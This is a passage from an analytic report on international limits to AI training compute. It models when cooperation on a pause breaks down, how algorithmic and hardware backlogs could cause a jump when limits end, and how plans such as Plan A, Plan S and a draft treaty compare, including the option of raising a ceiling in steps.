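The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. If the leader needs two months to restart its own work after detecting a violation, cooperation lasts eight months less. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the end date moves to month 25.5.

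All of these inputs are illustrative. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values that countries place on survival and control, and the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same scenario a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would be overtaken and still reach the final milestone first, because its research is much faster.

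The assumed growth in compute may be too fast. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports an Epoch AI finding that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubles every nine months, rather than the assumed six. Cooperation in Gan's example ends when compute has grown about ninefold, which would take about 28 months at this slower rate. This adjustment is rough, because slower growth also affects how quickly the follower catches up once it has started.

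### Would a backlog of ideas shorten the time to respond?

Gan's pause stops capability research altogether, so no ideas build up. Barnett's evidence suggests that much of that research would continue under a compute ceiling, so a country that broke the ceiling could use better methods as well as more chips.

Gan's equations can give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an idea that doubles compute efficiency helps the follower as much as doubling its chips. Chips double every six months in the model, so each doubling from ideas shortens the response time as much as another six months of waiting would. The table shows the result for three rates of progress. The first, 1.3-fold a year, is a low estimate for improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018. The second is the rate of the ten small ideas in the worked example, and the third is the threefold figure that Scher and colleagues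 use.

| Yearly gain from ideas | Catch-up time after 12 months | Catch-up time after 24 months | Cooperation ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Gan's case) | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| 1.3-fold | 8.0 months | 4.8 months | Month 15.9 |
| 1.9-fold | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | Month 12.8 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 months | 2.6 months | Month 10.5 |

A backlog would therefore shorten the response time, by about a third to a half after two years at the two higher rates. Gan calculates a similar case in which compute doubles every three months instead of six, which corresponds to ideas adding a fourfold gain each year. Cooperation then ends in month 10.9. The method behind the table would give month 9.5, so the table's dates may be slightly too early.

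The table probably also overstates the effect for an ordinary compute ceiling, where developers can use new ideas in the models they are allowed to train. The leader's best model would improve during the ceiling, so the follower would have further to go. Gains that shrink in larger runs would also help a rule-breaker less.

The calculation fits better when an agreement lets people study new methods but forbids using some of them. One example is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, under which companies must publish new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that a country breaking the deal could gain a large advantage almost at once by using all the forbidden techniques.

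Forethought is even more worried about chips, because in Plan A software progress pauses around 2030 while compute keeps growing, to about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a software intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root rule, the same increases in compute would make research 10 and 100 times as fast. Both sets of figures assume that AI can improve its own software without running short of experiments, which is disputed.

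Gan's main example may also be too optimistic about the starting gap. Under a shared ceiling, the best legal models in both countries would probably be close in capability, since neither could use more than the permitted compute. Gan considers this case separately, assuming that a secret advance becomes decisive once it has gained what a lab at full speed gains in the first 12 months. Under that assumption, each country has 12 months to respond at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two, and cooperation ends in month 12.4. If ideas also improve efficiency 1.9-fold a year, the response time after two years falls to about 2.1 months and cooperation ends in about month 8.

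In Gan's model, a follower's catch-up time depends more on access to the leader's ideas than on chips. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the 12-month catch-up time, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. Publishing everything discovered under a ceiling would therefore leave the leader less time to respond, though it would also make research easier to inspect.

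A small hidden project would gain less from the backlog than a government with large data centres, because some ideas help only in very large runs, which the project couldn't do unnoticed. One commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden architecture improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier have been rare. A hidden project could still use many smaller improvements, but everyone else could use them too.

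## How do proposed limits deal with the backlog, and does it count against them?

A ceiling that ends in a jump could still be better than no ceiling, because it also delays dangerous systems. Whether the delay outweighs the jump depends largely on when useful safety research gets done. People disagree about that, so their plans for slowing AI let different things accumulate.

### Does the jump outweigh the delay?

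In a 2023 debate, opponents of a pause on large training runs argued that safety researchers make progress when they can experiment on capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) had no general-purpose system to study and relied mostly on theory, much of which turned out to be of little use. Afterwards, developers learned to turn raw language models into helpful assistants by training them on human ratings. The opponents argued that a pause would bring back the conditions before GPT-3 while labs in countries outside the pause carried on, and that capabilities would rise quickly once it ended.

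One opponent of a pause also put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40% if a global pause worked, because they thought enforcing it would probably require some form of global government. They put the chance of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2%. They listed the jump in capabilities second among the harms. Someone with those estimates would oppose a worldwide ceiling even if it created no backlog.

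Supporters of international limits called this an attack on a proposal nobody was making. They wanted a pause only as a stopgap until permanent rules took effect, after which developers could build the systems they had shown to be safe. The opponent answered that the permanent rules might never take effect, so it was fair to ask what a stopgap would do without them.

Another reply is that anyone who thinks the jump would outweigh the delay has to show it. Suppose capabilities would normally rise by one point a year for ten years, but under a ceiling they stay at zero for nine years and then gain all ten points in the tenth. The smooth path has the advantage of giving people more time with powerful models. But delay is the direct effect of a ceiling, and the jump is a side effect.

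It is hard to show that the backlog makes a ceiling counterproductive. If AI would otherwise have become extremely capable within the ceiling's lifetime, the ceiling delays that whatever happens later. A pause would also reduce spending on chips, research and infrastructure, and money couldn't quickly make up for the missing work because some of it has to happen in sequence. The jump shortens the time researchers have with powerful models only if labs use up the overhang much faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. To make this objection, someone who expects that progress to take only a couple of years without a pause has to believe that labs would use up the overhang within months.

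Nvidia's 4090 graphics card ran models about four times as well as its predecessor. A commenter calculated that three more such generations in three years would let a billion dollars buy 64 times as much compute. If algorithms improved as much, the factor would be 4,096, and if spending also doubled each year, it would be about 32,000. This estimate is too high for two reasons. Nvidia's generations have come roughly two years apart, so chips would improve about eightfold in three years. Labs under a ceiling also use most better algorithms as they find them, so most of the 64-fold gain from algorithms wouldn't be part of the jump. With both corrections, chips and spending together give a factor of about 64.

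The commenters' argument about investment was stronger, because a ceiling on the largest runs would reduce investment much less than a broad halt would. One estimated that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain.

This report's worked example shows where the two sides disagree. Without a ceiling, effective compute grows nearly 16-fold a year. With a four-year ceiling, it stays far below that path until the ceiling ends, then returns to it. Suppose that some level of effective compute is dangerous, and that safety researchers learn more in a year when they have models within a factor of 16 of that level (a "close year") than in any other year (an "ordinary year").

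| Dangerous level (effective FLOP) | Reached without the ceiling | Reached with the ceiling | The ceiling allows more safety progress if a close year is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 × 10^25 | Year 1 | Year 4 | Any amount |
| 2.4 × 10^26 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Less than 3 ordinary years |
| 3.8 × 10^27 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Less than 2 ordinary years |
| 6 × 10^28 | Year 4 | Year 4 | Less than 1 ordinary year |

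In the third row, researchers without a ceiling get two ordinary years and one close year. With the ceiling, they get four ordinary years and then the jump. In the first row, the dangerous level is so near the ceiling that labs spend all four years close to it, so the ceiling is clearly better than no ceiling. In the last row, the ceiling delays nothing and researchers lose their close year.

The table assumes that labs return to the old path at once, which is the worst case for a ceiling. If labs needed a year to cover the last factor of 16, researchers would get their close year anyway, and the ceiling would do better in every row. So a ceiling looks worst to someone who expects danger to be several years off and catch-up to be almost instant, and who thinks most safety work needs near-dangerous models.

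Scher and colleagues would reject the second of those assumptions. They think alignment is probably a hard problem that researchers shouldn't rush, and they distrust plans to have early human-level AI solve it. They also want time for governments to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentration of power. Much of that work doesn't require a frontier model, which makes ordinary years more valuable.

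Supporters of a ceiling can also say that a government able to impose it could raise it gradually, so an abrupt end would be a choice. This is a good argument about planned endings, but it doesn't apply if a court, a new government or a rule-breaker ends the ceiling. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might even make an abrupt end more likely, because the United States and China would each have a veto on its council. If either blocked a higher limit, a country that wanted one would have to accept the veto or leave the agreement.

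### What each plan lets pile up

The draft treaty restricts algorithmic research as well as compute because, Scher and colleagues argue, limiting only one would let capabilities improve through the other. They worry mainly about what people could do during the agreement. If efficiency tripled each year, the limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three to keep the same assurance. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and nobody knows whether governments could monitor those. A breakthrough the size of the transformer, or a method outside deep learning that needs far less compute, could undermine the limit in the same way with little warning.

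The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose models, if they add a lot of capability or save a lot of compute
- training methods that spread a run over many sites or evade the thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

A technical body would sort the restricted work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned kind. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal.

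Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would also check the code of approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite American secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data and patents, and the limits that biologists accepted on recombinant DNA research in 1975.

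If this worked, few ideas would be waiting when the agreement ended, and chips would have improved less. But chip factories would keep running. Scher and colleagues recognize part of the resulting risk, that a country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. They would therefore make chip-making equipment harder to buy than chips.

If some research continued despite the ban, the draft's list of approved methods could make the jump larger. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on this list, so a new method that the technical body refused to approve would go unused until somebody left the agreement. If the list kept out the ten small ideas in the worked example, the step would grow from 4,300-fold to about 60,000-fold, just as it would if regulators kept lowering the ceiling.

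Plan A takes the opposite approach. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) dates the proposal to July 2026 and summarises its premise as being that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says the first principle is to buy time. He wants AI research to progress every year without an intelligence explosion.

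After a temporary shutdown, Plan A lets developers use more and more compute and tries to hold back algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs. It does this because governments can find, count and, as a last resort, destroy chips, but nobody can withdraw an algorithm once people know it. The AI Futures Project describes the arrangement as a reversible deal backed by "mutually assured chip destruction".

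The backlog under Plan A would be mostly hardware, which is why Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, compares it to dry tinder. The chips would be in use during the deal, but if the deal collapsed, their owners could quickly switch them to the research that Plan A had held back. Destroying chips would prevent this only if governments did it in time. The plan's designers accept that limiting compute instead would answer this objection and be easier to enforce.

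In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who seems to have worked on the scenario for months proposes such a version, called "Plan A*". It would heavily restrict the supply of compute instead of having many data centres built. Algorithmic progress would continue, but much more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The commenter thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds.

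Plan A* would leave little backlog to release at the end. If the chip stock hardly grew, the 625-fold increase in run size in the worked example would not happen, and neither would the gain that depends on scale. But models would improve throughout, and the estimate of 15 to 30 years depends on how much a shortage of compute slows the search for better methods. If algorithms improved 1.3-fold a year, the same chips would be about 50 times as effective after fifteen years. At 1.9-fold a year, the pace of the ten small ideas, they would be more than 15,000 times as effective. Plan A* therefore depends on algorithmic progress slowing considerably, as Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts when experimental compute stops growing.

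Plan S stops far more because it bans AI research that needs a lot of compute, so it allows no new large models. Its supporters hope it would last more than 25 years. It is similar to the treaty by Scher and colleagues. The AI Futures Project sketches Plan S only briefly, but calls it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

| Plan | Chips | Ideas | What a sudden end would release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
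| Ceiling on run size only | Keep growing | Keep coming, from small runs | Mostly chips, plus ideas that need scale |
| Draft treaty | Keep growing, under inspection | Mostly banned | Mostly chips |
| Plan A | Grow fast | Slowed and published | Chips, plus banned methods |
| Plan A* | Heavily restricted | Slowed by lack of compute | Little, because labs already use most ideas |
| Plan S | Existing chips remain | Mostly stop | Existing chips |

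A commenter proposed changing Plan S so that the United States, its allies and China would also destroy a large share of existing AI chips, along with the chip factories and the machines needed to build new ones. They would break up the teams that know how to run the factories. If the deal later collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive it. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips because they think that inspectors can track them and that existing AI is useful.

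The AI Futures Project thought this variant might be as good as Plan A, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, might matter a lot in one that had destroyed them. By 2040 such a project might have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years away from automating AI research. The commenter was less worried, because AI chips probably wear out after about five years and foreign spies would have a good chance of finding the site. So shrinking the hardware overhang would slow an open race after a collapse, but would make any chips a cheater had hidden more valuable.

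The same commenter doubted that governments could hold algorithms back, and described how an attempt might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its chatbot more pleasant to use. Academics tell the American regulator that the model also seems smarter, but standard tests don't show it. The regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with its Indian counterpart, three other developers have copied the method and are using it in larger runs. The commenter thinks such regulation could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress, and would favour whoever was readiest to bend the rules. Chips and factories are much easier for a government to control.

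This story is made up, but a ceiling on run size largely avoids the problem it describes, because regulators have to count operations, and perhaps lower the limit as methods improve, rather than judge whether a new method is dangerous.

### Who should see the new methods?

Under Plan A, developers would have to publish nearly all their research, including code and experimental results, while keeping the models' parameters secret. The plan's designers call this total research transparency. Their main reason is that regulators and outside experts would make better decisions if they could see what they were regulating. They also think a company has less reason to race for a better algorithm if its rivals can use the result immediately.

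Critics object that publication makes any backlog available to everyone. A country secretly breaking the deal could use each new method as it appeared, and anyone with an older model whose parameters are public might use it to make that model more capable. One commenter thinks that researchers who publish freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that controls on big data centres would then no longer help. This commenter wants legal penalties for spreading AI research instead. Another pointed out that governments could end secrecy later but could never undo publication.

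Plan A accepts that methods would spread. It compares three ways of allowing new research and gives a guess, for each, of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak to hidden projects. Methods leak more easily than a model's parameters because a person can remember a method, while the parameters are a very large file. If data leaving a research site were limited to about one megabyte a second, a description of an algorithm could get out almost at once, but a one-terabyte parameter file would need the whole connection for nearly 12 days.

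The last column of the table applies their guesses to the ten small ideas in the worked example, which are together worth a factor of 14. It measures the share that leaks on a logarithmic scale.

| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Gain available to a hidden project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish nearly everything | About 67% | 5.9-fold |
| Keep researchers on secure sites and publish edited reports | About 47% | 3.5-fold |
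| Let no people or reports out | About 14% | 1.4-fold |

The guesses are very rough, and the designers say they aren't security experts. If the guesses are about right, edited reports would protect much less than one might expect, and only near-total isolation would keep most ideas in. The designers think such isolation is extremely difficult and would stop the outside world from checking the work inside. They worry more about bad regulation than about hidden projects, and would rather prevent dangerous methods from being discovered than try to hide them.

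Publication might not discourage discovery much, however. One argument is that researchers like to publish, so a well-funded company that let them publish could attract better people and make faster progress. According to a comment in the AI Futures Project discussion, a member of the project found this convincing and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another commenter expected each company to concentrate on research that rivals couldn't use without its private data or special hardware.

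Plan A asks regulators to steer companies towards progress that spreads slowly, such as large libraries of training tasks and algorithms that help only in very large runs. Ideas that depend on scale are of little use to a small hidden project, so the policy makes small cheaters less dangerous. But it makes a breach by the United States or China more dangerous, because these are the ideas that add most to a jump when someone with a large stock of chips breaks the rules, and under Plan A that stock keeps growing.

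Secrecy has a similar weakness. Suppose the United States and China put inspectors in each other's labs but published nothing. If researchers found a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know it and each could use it in secret. A commenter who raised this case asked how the deal would survive after that. The advocate of secrecy replied that secrecy would still be better than publication, but expected disaster within three years either way.

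### Raising a ceiling in steps

Most proposals describe how a limit would work in much more detail than how it would end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending theirs, including an alignment field with years of successful results, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They don't specify how fast the limits should then rise.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how eight treaties on weapons and the environment end. None defines a success condition that would void the whole treaty. Their terms for ending mostly cover members that want to leave early. Finke assumes a ceiling on training compute much like the one in the draft treaty, and recommends raising it in gradual steps, each after some condition is met.

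The condition for lifting a limit affects the size of the jump. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but Finke rates it low on accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether AI has become safe to develop. Developers confident that the agreement would not be renewed could spend the time before it expired preparing. Governments might then have to tighten the limits, which would make them harder to enforce. Companies could also concentrate their lobbying around the end date.

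Conditions based on progress in safety score high on accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure that progress. One test that Finke considers would require a capable model to withstand a fixed amount of attack from well-paid testers. Companies would try to pass without making their models safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could try to stop them from passing.

Finke doesn't say how large the steps should be, but the worked example can show their effect. Suppose the ceiling has stood at 10^24 FLOP for four years, and the leading lab has enough chips for a run of 6.25 × 10^26 FLOP. Instead of lifting the limit all at once, the government raises it fivefold immediately and fivefold again every six months. To keep the arithmetic simple, no new ideas arrive during this period in the table, and the lab's chip stock stays the same.

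| Month | Limit (FLOP) | Effective FLOP of the best model | Time for the run on 100,000 H100s | Jump still open to a rule-breaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first increase | 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3 hours | 4,300-fold |
| 0 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 14 hours | 530-fold |
| 6 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3 days | 66-fold |
| 12 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 7.4 × 10^27 | 15 days | 8-fold |
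| 18 | 6.25 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^28 | 73 days | None |

Lifting the ceiling all at once would take the lab from the first row to the last in about three months, if nothing went wrong. The steps spread the same increase over a year and a half, with each step multiplying effective compute by about eight. Without a ceiling, effective compute grows nearly 16-fold a year, so each six-month step allows roughly nine months of ordinary progress. Capabilities would therefore still rise somewhat faster than usual.

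Smaller steps would also make forecasts more reliable. In one study described earlier, researchers forecast test scores fairly well for runs up to 6.7 times larger than those they had fitted. A fivefold step is within that range, but a 625-fold step is far outside it. A faulty recipe could also fail in a 14-hour run instead of a 73-day one. If a model turned out to be dangerous at month 6, the government could stop before the two remaining increases.

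Each increase also shrinks the advantage left for a rule-breaker, as the last column shows, because it lets law-abiding developers use some of the stored compute.

The schedule would take longer if chips kept accumulating. If the largest possible run kept growing fivefold a year during the exit, a limit that rose fivefold every six months would not catch up with it until month 36, after seven increases. A government that wanted a short exit would have to slow the growth of the chip stock during the ceiling or raise the limit in larger steps.

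Raising the ceiling in steps wouldn't stop developers from preparing. A lab that knew the dates could still buy 100,000 chips in advance and use them to serve customers until it was allowed to train on them. But it could use only a fivefold increase at each step, so preparing would gain it much less than if the ceiling were lifted all at once. If each increase also depended on safety tests, the lab couldn't be sure of the dates, and buying chips early just for the large run would be riskier.

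Finke's own recommendation allows an abrupt end. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend it by two years or end it. Ending it then would lift the limit all at once, which the steps are meant to prevent, and every developer would have known the date for years.

A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building a large data centre, since the fastest known construction of one took about four months. Four months' notice would do little to spread out a jump. If a member prepared during the notice period, then did two weeks of test runs and a 73-day training run, it would have a model trained on 625 times the old limit about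 seven months after announcing its withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, which would be long enough for the remaining members to complete the whole 18-month schedule. But a longer notice period would also hold members back for longer if an outsider were catching up, and Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if there were no such outsider.
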